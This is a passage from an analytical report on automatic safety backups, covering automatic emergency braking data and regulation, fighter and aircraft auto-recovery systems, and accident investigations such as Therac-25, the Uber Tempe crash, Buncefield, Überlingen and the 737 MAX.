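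This method overstates the benefit of AEB if careful people tend to buy cars with it. Careful drivers cause fewer crashes than other people but are hit from behind about as often, so the estimate would include the effect of their caution. The results by model year are some evidence against this. Buyers could often choose whether to have AEB in 2015, but by 2023 twenty carmakers had put it on at least 95 percent of their lighter vehicles. They did so under a voluntary commitment described in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. If cautious buyers explained most of the effect, it should have shrunk as the choice disappeared, but it grew, though improving technology could have hidden some shrinkage.

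PARTS also checked its method on cars whose mileage it knew. It found a 50 percent reduction when it counted crashes per mile and a 48 percent reduction with its usual method. An IIHS study of pickup trucks measured crashes per registered vehicle per year and found a 43 percent reduction, according to F&I Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say*. Because three methods with different weaknesses all gave reductions between 40 and 50 percent, the effect is unlikely to be an illusion. These figures already reflect any extra risks that drivers take because they feel protected.

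The improvement over time is modest and less certain. Out of every 100 front-to-rear crashes that would have happened without AEB, 54 still happened in the older cars and 48 in the newer ones, so six years of better cameras and software removed about one in nine of the remaining crashes. The comparison is shaky because so few new cars lack AEB that those without it may be unusual, such as stripped-down versions for company fleets.

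People outside the PARTS partnership also cannot see which designs do best, and the carmakers themselves get only combined, anonymous results. These carmakers sell about 90 percent of new cars in the United States. Each has a vote on what the partnership does, and decisions must be unanimous. They probably would not have shared their data on other terms, but as a result the study cannot show whether the cars with the most advanced learned perception are the ones that improved.

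### Pedestrians, darkness and speed

PARTS found a 9 percent reduction in crashes with pedestrians and other non-motorists. This was much smaller than the 49 percent reduction for cars, but it was the first statistically significant effect PARTS had found for non-motorists. An earlier IIHS study by Jessica Cicchino, published in 2022, found about 27 percent fewer pedestrian crashes. The two results are not directly comparable because PARTS also counted cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs.

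Cicchino's results by driving condition matter more than her average. She found no evidence that the systems worked on dark roads without street lights, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or while the car was turning. About three-quarters of American pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, so a system can prevent a sizable share of crashes and still miss many of the fatal ones. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, told Carrier Management (2024) that the institute had asked for a federal requirement because of this weakness in the dark.

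Pedestrian detection is also the part of AEB that depends most on the trained network. A car ahead is large and made of metal, so it reflects radar well, and it usually has rear lights. A person in a dark coat reflects radar less well, has no lights, and may step into the road from behind a parked van.

High speed makes it harder to stop in time, even when detection is perfect. With the brakes assumed in the earlier stopping-distance calculation, a car needs 10 metres to stop from 25 mph (40 km/h) and 54 metres from 62 mph (100 km/h), so the watchdog has to detect the hazard more than five times as far away at the higher speed.

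Recent tests suggest that carmakers have not solved either problem. NHTSA has begun testing model year 2025 vehicles for its consumer ratings, and *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, its November 2026 announcement, reports preliminary results in which AEB does not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The announcement gives no figures, so it is impossible to judge how badly the cars failed.

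### Braking for nothing

When a car brakes hard on an empty road, usually no police report is filed, so evidence about false activations comes mainly from drivers' complaints and from the investigations and recalls that sometimes follow.

In February 2022 NHTSA began investigating about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints that the cars braked with nothing in the way, a few of them involving collisions. The agency widened the investigation to nearly 3 million vehicles in 2024. In 2019 Mazda recalled about 35,000 cars because their software could detect obstacles that were not there.

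Trucks have the same problem with false braking. *NHTSA*, a report in the American truckers' magazine Land Line, describes an investigation of certain Freightliner trucks that has been open since May 2023. It began with 18 complaints, and some of the trucks came to a complete stop in a traffic lane. Truckers have told regulators that the shadow of a bridge or a guardrail on a bend set off their brakes. In those cases, the sensors may have worked correctly and the software misjudged what they detected.

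Complaints can't be used to calculate the rate of false activations, because most drivers startled by an activation never write to a regulator, some who do will have overlooked a real hazard, and nobody counts the miles driven without incident. The 278 Honda complaints amount to about one for every 6,000 cars, but the true number of false activations could be many times higher.

A hypothetical example shows why the rate of needless braking matters. Suppose 1,000 drivers would together hit the vehicle ahead ten times a year, and AEB prevents five of those crashes. If each car also brakes hard needlessly once every two years, that makes 500 needless stops a year, or 100 for every crash prevented. If the car behind fails to stop 1% of the time, needless braking causes five crashes a year, as many as AEB prevents.

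PARTS's mileage check is evidence against an effect that large. In the example, hits from behind would rise from ten a year to 15, because the prevented crashes are ones in which the car hits another vehicle's rear. The usual method, which treats hits from behind as a measure of time in traffic, would then compare 5/15 with 10/10 and give a 67 percent reduction, while a count per mile would give the true 50 percent. PARTS got 48 and 50 percent from the two methods. Needless braking therefore cannot be causing crashes on that scale, unless some other error is hiding them. It may well be causing a few, and it certainly annoys people, which matters if they switch the system off.

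### The dispute over the American rule

The voluntary commitment that carmakers have now fulfilled required very little, since a car could pass by slowing from 25 mph to 15 mph before hitting the target. In 2021 Congress told the Department of Transportation to set a minimum standard, and in May 2024 NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127) for cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds.

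| | Voluntary commitment (2016) | FMVSS 127 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | Slow by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid contact at up to 62 mph, and brake at up to 90 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Detect them in daylight and darkness, and brake at up to 45 mph |
| Deadline | 2023 for lighter vehicles, 2026 for heavier ones | September 2029, which NHTSA proposes to move to September 2031 |

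NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a French version of a Reuters report, puts the expected cost at $354 million a year and the net benefits at at least $5.8 billion over the vehicles' lifetimes. In NHTSA's announcement of the rule, an official said the technology was "now mature enough to require it in all new cars and light trucks".

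The carmakers disagreed, and their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, petitioned for changes. In November 2024 NHTSA clarified the requirements for warning signals and corrected an error in one pedestrian test, but it rejected the other requests (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The Alliance sued in January 2025, calling the rule "practically impossible with available technology" (quoted in Carrier Management, 2025). Three days later the new Trump administration froze pending regulations. In February 2025 the court put the case on hold while the government reviewed the rule (National Law Review, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

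On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed the two-year delay. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected", and the agency worried that carmakers might be unable to certify some vehicles and therefore to sell them. The proposal would also clarify how far a test speed may differ from its target, and add checks that the system can detect its own faults and alert the driver. Small manufacturers would have until 2032. The public will have 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal.

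Safety campaigners called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety found it odd that the same department was hurrying driverless cars onto the road, since those cars also depend on automatic braking (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The Alliance welcomed the proposal but also wants the requirements changed. It predicts that cars built to the current standard would brake erratically and that manufacturers might withdraw some models.

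Part of the disagreement arises because the last moment at which a driver can avoid a crash by braking differs from the last moment for swerving. With the brakes assumed above, a car heading for a stationary vehicle must start braking 0.9 seconds before it would hit at 25 mph, but 1.9 seconds before at 62 mph. The time needed to swerve hardly changes with speed, and is about 0.9 seconds for a car moving 2 metres sideways at 5 m/s².

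At 25 mph, a watchdog can wait until swerving is nearly impossible and still stop in time. At 62 mph, it has to brake a second before that point, when an alert driver may be about to change lanes. If it waits that extra second, the car hits the obstacle at about 48 mph. Engineers must therefore choose between fewer needless interventions and avoiding the collision completely at high speed. A better camera will not remove this conflict, because the watchdog would still have no information about the driver's intentions. It could perhaps learn to infer them from the steering wheel or the driver's gaze.

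The carmakers' complaint therefore has a sound basis. But nobody has shown how often cars that meet the standard would brake unnecessarily, and the prediction comes from companies that would have to pay for the improvements. NHTSA has now asked for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking. It would have done better to collect those data before setting or delaying the standard.

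The argument about swerving is also much weaker for pedestrians. Traffic is slower in most places where people walk, and the main difficulty there is detecting them in the dark. NHTSA could keep the earlier date for night-time pedestrian detection and give carmakers longer to meet the high-speed requirement, though its own tests suggest that some carmakers would still struggle with low light. The proposal delays both requirements, even though AEB's record is weakest for pedestrians at night.

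### Waiting for the last moment

This problem is easier for Auto GCAS, the model-based watchdog that pulls an F-16 out of a dive. Its designers could set it to act at almost the last possible moment and still expect the aircraft to avoid the ground entirely.

The system always uses the same recovery, a roll to wings level and a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. It checks the path of this recovery, with a safety buffer added, against its terrain map. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the developers measured the remaining room as *time available*, which is zero when a recovery started now would just scrape the ground and increases as the aircraft has more room.

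To decide how small that time should get before the system acts, researchers in 1995 asked pilots to dive at the ground at various angles and speeds, pull up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting, and then rate their own timing and anxiety. The developers used the results to choose a limit of 1.5 seconds. Hobbs and colleagues write that an alert pilot would already have pulled up by the time less than 1.5 seconds remained, so an intervention after that point does not count as a nuisance.

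This rule gives pilots who are in control time to pull up first. Fighter pilots dive at the ground on purpose, and a watchdog that reacted to every steep dive would mostly interrupt pilots who knew what they were doing. Once those pilots have pulled up, nearly everyone still diving is unconscious, disoriented or looking at something else. A larger share of activations therefore respond to real emergencies, even with the same sensors.

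The timing of the rescue in May 2016 fits this account. The instructor first called on the student to recover as the jet descended through 12,500 feet, and the system took over at 9,000 feet, at about the time of the third call. Based on the average speed of the dive, the system acted about four seconds after the instructor's first call. A system that intervened as early as the instructor did would also have saved this pilot, with more height to spare, but it would have interfered with many pilots who were conscious.

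Acting late leaves little time to correct a mistake. At the speed of that dive, the aircraft travels more than 1,300 feet in 1.5 seconds, and errors in the map or in the aircraft's estimate of its position reduce the margin. A pilot who wants to fly very low can choose a setting with smaller buffers and accept less protection. The developers also had to make sure that a failed navigation unit could not make the system roll the aircraft upside down and "pull up" into the ground. Separate monitors check the equipment and disable the automatic recovery if they find a fault. This makes harmful interventions less likely but leaves some pilots without a backup.

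Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credits Auto GCAS with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. A company executive gave the figures while announcing a sale in December 2026, but they deserve more trust than most such claims. An unconscious pilot in a steep dive a few seconds from the ground would almost certainly have died without the system, and Auto GCAS is required to record data about every recovery, so investigators can check what the aircraft was doing. Nobody can be as confident that AEB saved a particular driver, because that driver might have looked up in time.

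The count averages about one aircraft a year since the system entered service in late 2014. It excludes misses and needless pull-ups, so the system's coverage cannot be calculated from it. Hobbs and colleagues mention a reliability of 98 percent, which reassured test pilots, but they do not define the figure. If it meant one miss in 50 demands, the system would be far too unreliable to be a nuclear reactor's only protection, but it would still greatly improve the chances of a pilot who is already unconscious.

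### Landing without the pilot

Auto GCAS gives control back after a few seconds. If the pilot never wakes up, the aircraft needs somebody or something to land it.

Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, developed Autoland to land an aircraft when the pilot cannot. American regulators first approved it in 2020, for a small propeller aircraft. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, and it can start itself if it detects that the pilot may be incapacitated. It chooses an airport, taking account of distance, runway length, fuel, weather and terrain. It flies there, announces its plans on the radio, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts the engine down. As far as Garmin's public descriptions show, it follows programmed rules rather than a learned model.

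Autoland has a much larger job than a watchdog usually does. AEB and Auto GCAS each perform one manoeuvre, while Autoland has to get every stage of a flight right. Its safe state is a stationary aircraft on a runway, perhaps half an hour away. If the job had ten stages and each went well 99 percent of the time, the whole flight would succeed only about 90 percent of the time. Each component therefore has to be much more reliable than the flight as a whole needs to be. Autoland also mostly loses the usual advantage of a watchdog, which is being simpler than the system it monitors.

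This system has more time to act, because an aircraft in level flight with fuel in its tanks can wait a minute or two while the system tries to get a response from the pilot. That makes an unneeded takeover easy to avoid, and the pilot can easily cancel one by taking back control at any time.

According to Garmin, Autoland was first used from start to finish in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A twin-engined Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged by itself because the cabin pressure had fallen too low. It radioed controllers that the pilot was incapacitated and landed the aircraft safely at an airport near Denver.

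In fact both pilots were conscious. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said they chose to leave the system in control because they were surrounded by cloud, ice and mountains and did not know what else might go wrong. Autoland had detected a real hazard but was wrong about the crew's condition. The mistake was harmless, and thin air is a sensible trigger, since a crew short of oxygen may not notice that their judgement is failing.

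One landing proves that Autoland can land an aircraft outside a test flight, in bad weather and over difficult ground, but it gives almost no evidence of how often the system would fail. By the rule of thumb used earlier, Garmin would need about 460 such emergencies without a failure to show that Autoland fails no more than once in 100. Test flights can supply some of that evidence, but healthy pilots fly them and are ready to intervene. The King Air's crew were also ready to intervene, whereas a passenger alone with an unconscious pilot could not have corrected a bad approach.

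## Accident investigations involving backup systems

Investigators have reconstructed in detail how several backups failed, but none of the investigators quoted here asked whether a learned watchdog would have changed the outcome. The answers given here for each kind of failure are therefore analysis rather than findings from the investigations.

### Backups that someone removed

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, describe six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so the 1993 paper's reconstruction from public documents has to serve in place of an official report.

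The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment needs a far stronger electron beam, because a metal target in its path turns the electrons into X-rays and absorbs much of the energy. If the strong beam came on when the target was not in place, it hit the patient directly. In lecture slides on the paper, Feitelson attributes the overdoses to race conditions, faults in which the result depends on the exact timing of events such as an operator's keystrokes. An operator who corrected the settings quickly could leave the machine set up partly for one treatment and partly for the other.

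Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015) explains that the Therac-25 had no hardware interlocks or supervisory circuits, so one computer was both the primary control and the only watchdog. An earlier model, the Therac-20, contained the same kind of software error but had hardware interlocks, so the error blew fuses instead of injuring patients. *The Therac-25 Incidents* adds that the manufacturer's first safety analysis left out the software, although safety depended almost entirely on it.

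In February 1987 the manufacturer of the Therac-25 announced changes that included a hardware shutdown circuit. The circuit measures the radiation and stops the beam after a single pulse if the level is unsafe. Leveson and Turner point out that this protects against many hardware failures and software errors, since the circuit does not need to identify the cause. Thirty years later Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that software still often replaces hardware backups, and often controls the ones that remain.

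On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a backup, Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives two reasons for this. Both companies' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brake unit had no rule for choosing between two braking commands.

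The table sets the recorded events beside Volvo's later simulation of its own system.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Uber's software | Volvo's system, in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Classifies her as a bicycle | Warns the driver at 2.5 seconds |
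| 1.5 | 44 mph | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Brakes at 1.4 seconds |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Recognises an emergency and starts a one-second wait | |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | |
| 0 | 39 mph | Impact | |

Every time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

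Uber's engineers included the one-second wait because they worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. During the wait, the software held back from braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the wait began. After the wait, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not just to reduce the impact.

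The software also limited the build-up of braking to 5 m/s² per second, so reaching its maximum of 7 m/s² took 1.4 seconds. By a rough calculation, braking immediately within these limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the car would have hit the pedestrian at about 22 mph, or perhaps missed her, since she was still walking.

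All this left the human operator as the only backup. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Uber had put two people in each car until the previous autumn, when it gave both jobs to one person, partly to run more cars.

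Volvo simulated 20 variations in the woman's speed and direction. In 17, its system slowed the car enough to give her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. These results are probably optimistic, because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at about 44 mph, and the pedestrian function was designed for speeds up to 43 mph. Still, the road was dry and lit, and even half the reduction in impact speed that Volvo calculated would have given her a much better chance of surviving.

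By December 2018, nine months after the crash, Uber had changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which braking command would take priority, so its system and Volvo's could run together. Uber also dropped the one-second wait, put a second person back in the car and limited tests to 25 mph. It reported no increase in false alarms at that speed, although they would be harder to avoid at 45 mph, when the car has to react to objects farther away.

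A learned watchdog would have added nothing useful to the Therac-25. A circuit can measure radiation directly, and another layer of software might have made the designers more comfortable about leaving out the hardware. In Tempe, the car already had a suitable backup for detecting the pedestrian, and a learned one that relied on Uber's classifications would have shared their faults. A learned watchdog that monitors the operator is more promising. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that sound a chime and notify a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. In the three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds, so such a system would have had several chances to act before the pedestrian stepped into the road.

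### A switch that nobody knew was disabled

The backup at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London had been installed and tested, and it appeared ready. *Buncefield*, the official account of the accident's underlying causes by the COMAH Competent Authority (HSE and the Environment Agency), describes what happened on the night of 10 December 2005.

Petrol was flowing into Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. At 3:05 in the morning the level gauge stuck. The control room had three alarms for successively higher levels, but all three relied on that gauge, so none could sound. A separate switch near the top of the tank should then have closed the inlet valves, but it did not work. At 5:37 petrol began to pour out of the roof vents. A vapour cloud spread to about 360 metres across and exploded just after 6:01, probably when the fire pump started and made a spark. More than 40 people were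 injured but nobody died, perhaps because it was early on a Sunday. The fire burned for five days.

The switch was a hardwired watchdog with a lever for testing. Raising the lever simulated a full tank. The lever could also drop below the horizontal, a position intended for tanks where the switch had to detect a low level. On Tank 912 that position disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the installers thought it was only to prevent tampering and did not fit it. Without it, staff could leave the lever down after a test, or the lever could fall by itself.

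The usual formula for hidden faults assumes that a test leaves the device working. At Buncefield the test could disable the switch, so testing it more often would have given staff more chances to leave it disabled. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below the horizontal. This is a better remedy than a warning label because the lever can no longer reach the dangerous position.

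The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again. They did not always log the fault, so the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. Staff had also run the tank for about three months in 2004 knowing that its previous high-level switch did not work. An emergency stop button on the control screen had never been connected to anything.

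The level alarms had also become part of the primary control, which left the disabled switch as the only watchdog. Supervisors relied on the alarms to decide when to stop filling, and when storage space was short, they sometimes let the level rise past the "high" alarm or even the "high-high" one.

A model-based check could have caught the stuck gauge before the tank overflowed two and a half hours later. Fuel was entering the tank at 550 cubic metres an hour before the flow increased that night, so ten minutes of pumping added about 92 cubic metres, or 1.5 percent of the tank's capacity. A gauge that shows no change after ten minutes at that rate must be wrong, unless fuel is leaving just as fast. But the supervisors could not see the flow rate in that pipeline, and they often filled tanks while emptying them into road tankers.

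According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the gauging system had a function that compared a tank's expected movement with its actual movement, but staff had not set it up correctly for Tank 912. The Competent Authority mentions a similar alarm only in later versions of the system. In both accounts, the missing check did not require machine learning.

A learned watchdog might have learned from the earlier episodes to recognise the flat line on the screen, but its alarm would have gone to supervisors who already knew the gauge stuck and were used to working around it. The watchdog would not have discovered the disabled switch unless it could also read the lever's position. After the fire, the official investigation board called for independent, automatic overfill protection that does not wait for an operator, according to Process Engineering's *Lessons from Buncefield*.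 Such protection addresses the main weakness more directly than a better alarm would.

### When the backup and a person disagree

Airliners carry a model-based watchdog called the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS. It uses radio signals from other aircraft to track their distance and altitude and estimate when they will be closest. It then acts in two stages:

1. A *traffic advisory* announces "traffic, traffic", so that the pilots look for the other aircraft and prepare to act.
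2. A *resolution advisory* orders the pilots to climb or descend, usually at 1,500 feet a minute. They should disconnect the autopilot and begin the manoeuvre within five seconds.

If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other an order to descend. If the danger persists, TCAS can order a faster climb or descent of 2,500 feet a minute or, under strict conditions, reverse both orders. It cannot fly the aircraft, so its success depends on both crews obeying.

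On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, describes the sequence of events.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
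|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both start to descend |
| 29 | The controller tells the Tupolev again to descend quickly |
| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear |
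| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

The controller was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested. Technicians had switched off his main telephone line, and he had spent too long trying to reach another airport by phone. The technicians' work had also disabled a visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision, and he did not know it was off. A sound alert went off 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it.

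The BFU concluded that the controller's late instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not acted. The TCAS orders would also have prevented it if both crews had followed them. Only one combination of responses was fatal:

| | Boeing obeys TCAS and descends | Boeing stays level |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev obeys TCAS and climbs** | Safe | Safe |
| **Tupolev obeys the controller and descends** | Collision | Safe |

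Two backups that would each have worked alone caused a disaster together. Reliability theory's assumption that a second backup adds another chance to prevent harm holds only if the two cannot give opposite orders. Shutdown valves on a gas tank avoid this problem because both can only close. Aircraft have no equivalent safe state, so whether an order is safe depends on what the other aircraft is doing.

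TCAS could not correct the conflict either. It could reverse its orders only if, among other conditions, the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The designers set these conditions to prevent repeated reversals, which would have made pilots distrust the system. Two aircraft descending side by side never met them. TCAS II version 7.1 later improved the reversal logic for such encounters.

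The Tupolev's crew had also received contradictory guidance. Their manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order but described air traffic control as the basic means of avoiding collisions. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, told pilots in its rules to use their best judgement. A co-pilot with no assigned duties on the flight pointed out twice that TCAS was ordering a climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down.

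The BFU argued for a single rule, that pilots must obey a TCAS order at once and then tell the controller. It reasoned that when TCAS issues an order, the crew has no better information than TCAS has, and only the TCAS units coordinate their orders with each other. ICAO has since adopted the rule that pilots follow a TCAS order even when a controller tells them to do the opposite.

Albright (2012) writes in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* that the United States already had such a rule. He also describes a January 2001 incident over Japan in which a trainee controller's instruction contradicted TCAS and two airliners carrying 677 people nearly collided. That incident happened 17 months before Überlingen but did not lead to a clear international rule.

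TCAS detected the danger at Überlingen correctly and in time, so better detection would not have prevented the collision. A learned watchdog that monitored the radio might have picked up the controller's instruction to the Tupolev to descend, and ordered the Boeing to climb. But it would have had only seven seconds, and if the systems on the two aircraft interpreted the controller's words differently, they could have ordered both crews in the same direction. Automatically sending every TCAS order to the controller's screen would be simpler, and a busy crew would not have to report it, but the aircraft had no such link in 2002.

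### Where TCAS does not give orders

A rule about which instruction to follow does not help when the backup system gives none. On 29 January 2025 an army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) lists several safety issues, including gaps in both aircraft's alerting and collision-avoidance technology, the design of the helicopter routes, the controllers' workload and heavy reliance on pilots to keep apart by eye.

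The jet's TCAS worked as designed, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, but altitude limits prevented it from ordering a climb or descent. TCAS gives no such orders below roughly 1,000 feet above the ground, and the aircraft collided at about 300 feet. Near the ground, an order to descend could cause a crash. Aircraft also fly so close together around busy airports that many orders would be false alarms.

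Below the limit, TCAS can only announce traffic, and American guidance forbids pilots from manoeuvring on such an announcement alone, according to an NTSB (2026) staff presentation. Investigators asked five of the airline's pilots about the limits, and only one could state the limit that applied in this accident. The watchdog therefore lost most of its authority where aircraft fly closest together, and many pilots may not have known exactly when that happened.

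The helicopter had no built-in traffic alert. Its crew, who were using night-vision goggles, believed they could see the jet, and radio interference kept them from hearing part of an instruction to pass behind it. They were also flying above the permitted height for their route.

The NTSB's 50 recommendations include upgrades to existing collision-avoidance systems, according to *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026), from the American pilots' union ALPA. FLYING's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* puts ADS-B In at the top of the list. This equipment receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast and can show them to the pilots.

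Investigators also concluded that two newer systems, ACAS Xa and ACAS Xr, could have greatly reduced the risk. Both are still model-based. Engineers calculate the best response to each situation in advance, using a model that gives probabilities for how aircraft will move.

A learned watchdog is more plausible for low-altitude traffic than it was for the Überlingen encounter. It might learn to distinguish a helicopter following its route from one drifting into a landing jet's path, and so warn earlier without constant false alarms. Airports record thousands of close passes that could serve as training data, but almost no collisions. Because a wrong order at 300 feet is dangerous, it would be sensible to start by using the watchdog only to warn controllers or pilots, and to leave orders to climb or turn to a system that engineers can check more fully.

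### Backups that act on bad data

In the Boeing 737 MAX, one faulty sensor was enough to make a protective function dangerous. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which changed how it handled at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software without machine learning that pushed the nose down when that angle became too large. MCAS was officially a handling aid, but it worked much like a watchdog with authority to take over, because it did nothing in ordinary flight and acted when the measured angle crossed a limit.

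The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The pilots countered it with switches on the controls, but about five seconds after they stopped, MCAS pushed the nose down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people.

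A false reading from a single sensor could activate MCAS, and the system had enough authority over the tail to make that error deadly. Each activation could move the tail by as much as 2.5 degrees, about four times the 0.6 degrees in Boeing's early safety assessment, and nothing limited how often it could act. Pilots therefore had to counter the system repeatedly, when the error might otherwise have caused only one jolt. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and stays inactive if they disagree too much. It acts only once for each high-angle event, and the pilots can always overpower it by pulling back on the control column.

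The first change makes false activations less likely, and the other two make them less harmful. Designers need both, because extra sensors do not guarantee good data. Littlewood and Rushby attribute an Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in October 2008 to a poor algorithm for rejecting false spikes in angle-of-attack data. They point out that the software that processes sensor readings can be a single point of failure even when the rest of the system has diverse backups.

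A learned watchdog could detect a physically unlikely angle-of-attack reading by comparing it with speed, acceleration and engine power. That might help an aircraft with only one working sensor. The 737 MAX had a second sensor, so simply comparing the two readings would have revealed the fault. If a learned system had replaced MCAS but still relied on one sensor and could activate any number of times, it could have failed in the same way, and investigators would have found the failure harder to explain.

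### Watchdogs that monitor the wrong property

In the two Airbus incidents mentioned under reliability theory, the requirements were faulty because they had the watchdog check a poor indicator of the danger. Leveson and Turner write that most computer-related accidents have come from errors in the software's requirements rather than from coding mistakes like those in the Therac-25.

In the first incident Littlewood and Rushby discuss, on 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 (G-VATL) was flying from Hong Kong to London when two of its four engines stopped. The tanks feeding them were empty, and the tanks feeding the other two engines were very low, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on the aircraft. The crew declared an emergency and landed in Amsterdam.

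Two computers controlled the pumps that moved fuel between the tanks. They compared their condition, and the healthier one took charge. Both had known faults that the rules allowed the aircraft to fly with, but the one that took charge could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate unit monitored the fuel level and correctly generated a low-fuel warning. The computer that displayed warnings ignored it, because it was programmed to accept that warning only when both fuel-control computers had failed.

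Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms, because a working fuel-control computer has more sensor data than the simple monitor. But the rule let the primary control block its own watchdog's warning. The control and the monitor also depended on the same mistaken test of whether a fuel-control computer was healthy, which made this a common-cause failure in the requirements. Investigators recommended that the simple monitor always be able to trigger the warning.

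Littlewood and Rushby would also monitor how fuel is distributed among the tanks. An unusual distribution would appear much earlier in the flight than a low level in one tank, and should cause few false alarms. They recommend choosing the properties to monitor from the safety case, the argument that a system is safe, because those properties describe what must remain true of the whole aircraft. Checking whether each component follows its own specification is less useful when the specification is wrong.

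American Airlines Flight 903 had the opposite problem, a false activation. On 12 May 1997, the crew of an Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor that checked the data passing between the aircraft's instruments treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign that the data connection had failed. The aircraft was actually rolling that fast, so the monitor reset the connection, and the main flight displays went blank for a time while the pilots needed them for the recovery.

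The monitor did what its specification required, but extreme motion was a poor sign of a broken data connection, and a false activation was most likely in the kind of emergency where it would do most harm. Littlewood and Rushby doubt that engineers could have built a much better monitor from the available data. They suggest changing the system instead, for example by adding checksums, short codes that let the receiver detect whether data has changed in transit. A checksum tests the data connection directly, so the aircraft's motion does not affect the result.

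A learned watchdog could probably have detected the unusual fuel distribution on G-VATL, but so could a short list of limits that engineers can inspect. Designers would also have been just as tempted to suppress the watchdog's warnings, perhaps more so if it had a history of false alarms. On Flight 903, learning from ordinary flights might have made things worse, because those flights contain almost no rapid rolls and the model would have learned to treat real ones as sensor faults. Engineers could add simulated stalls to the training data, but they would first have to think of the situation that the original designers overlooked.

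### Successes that leave no report

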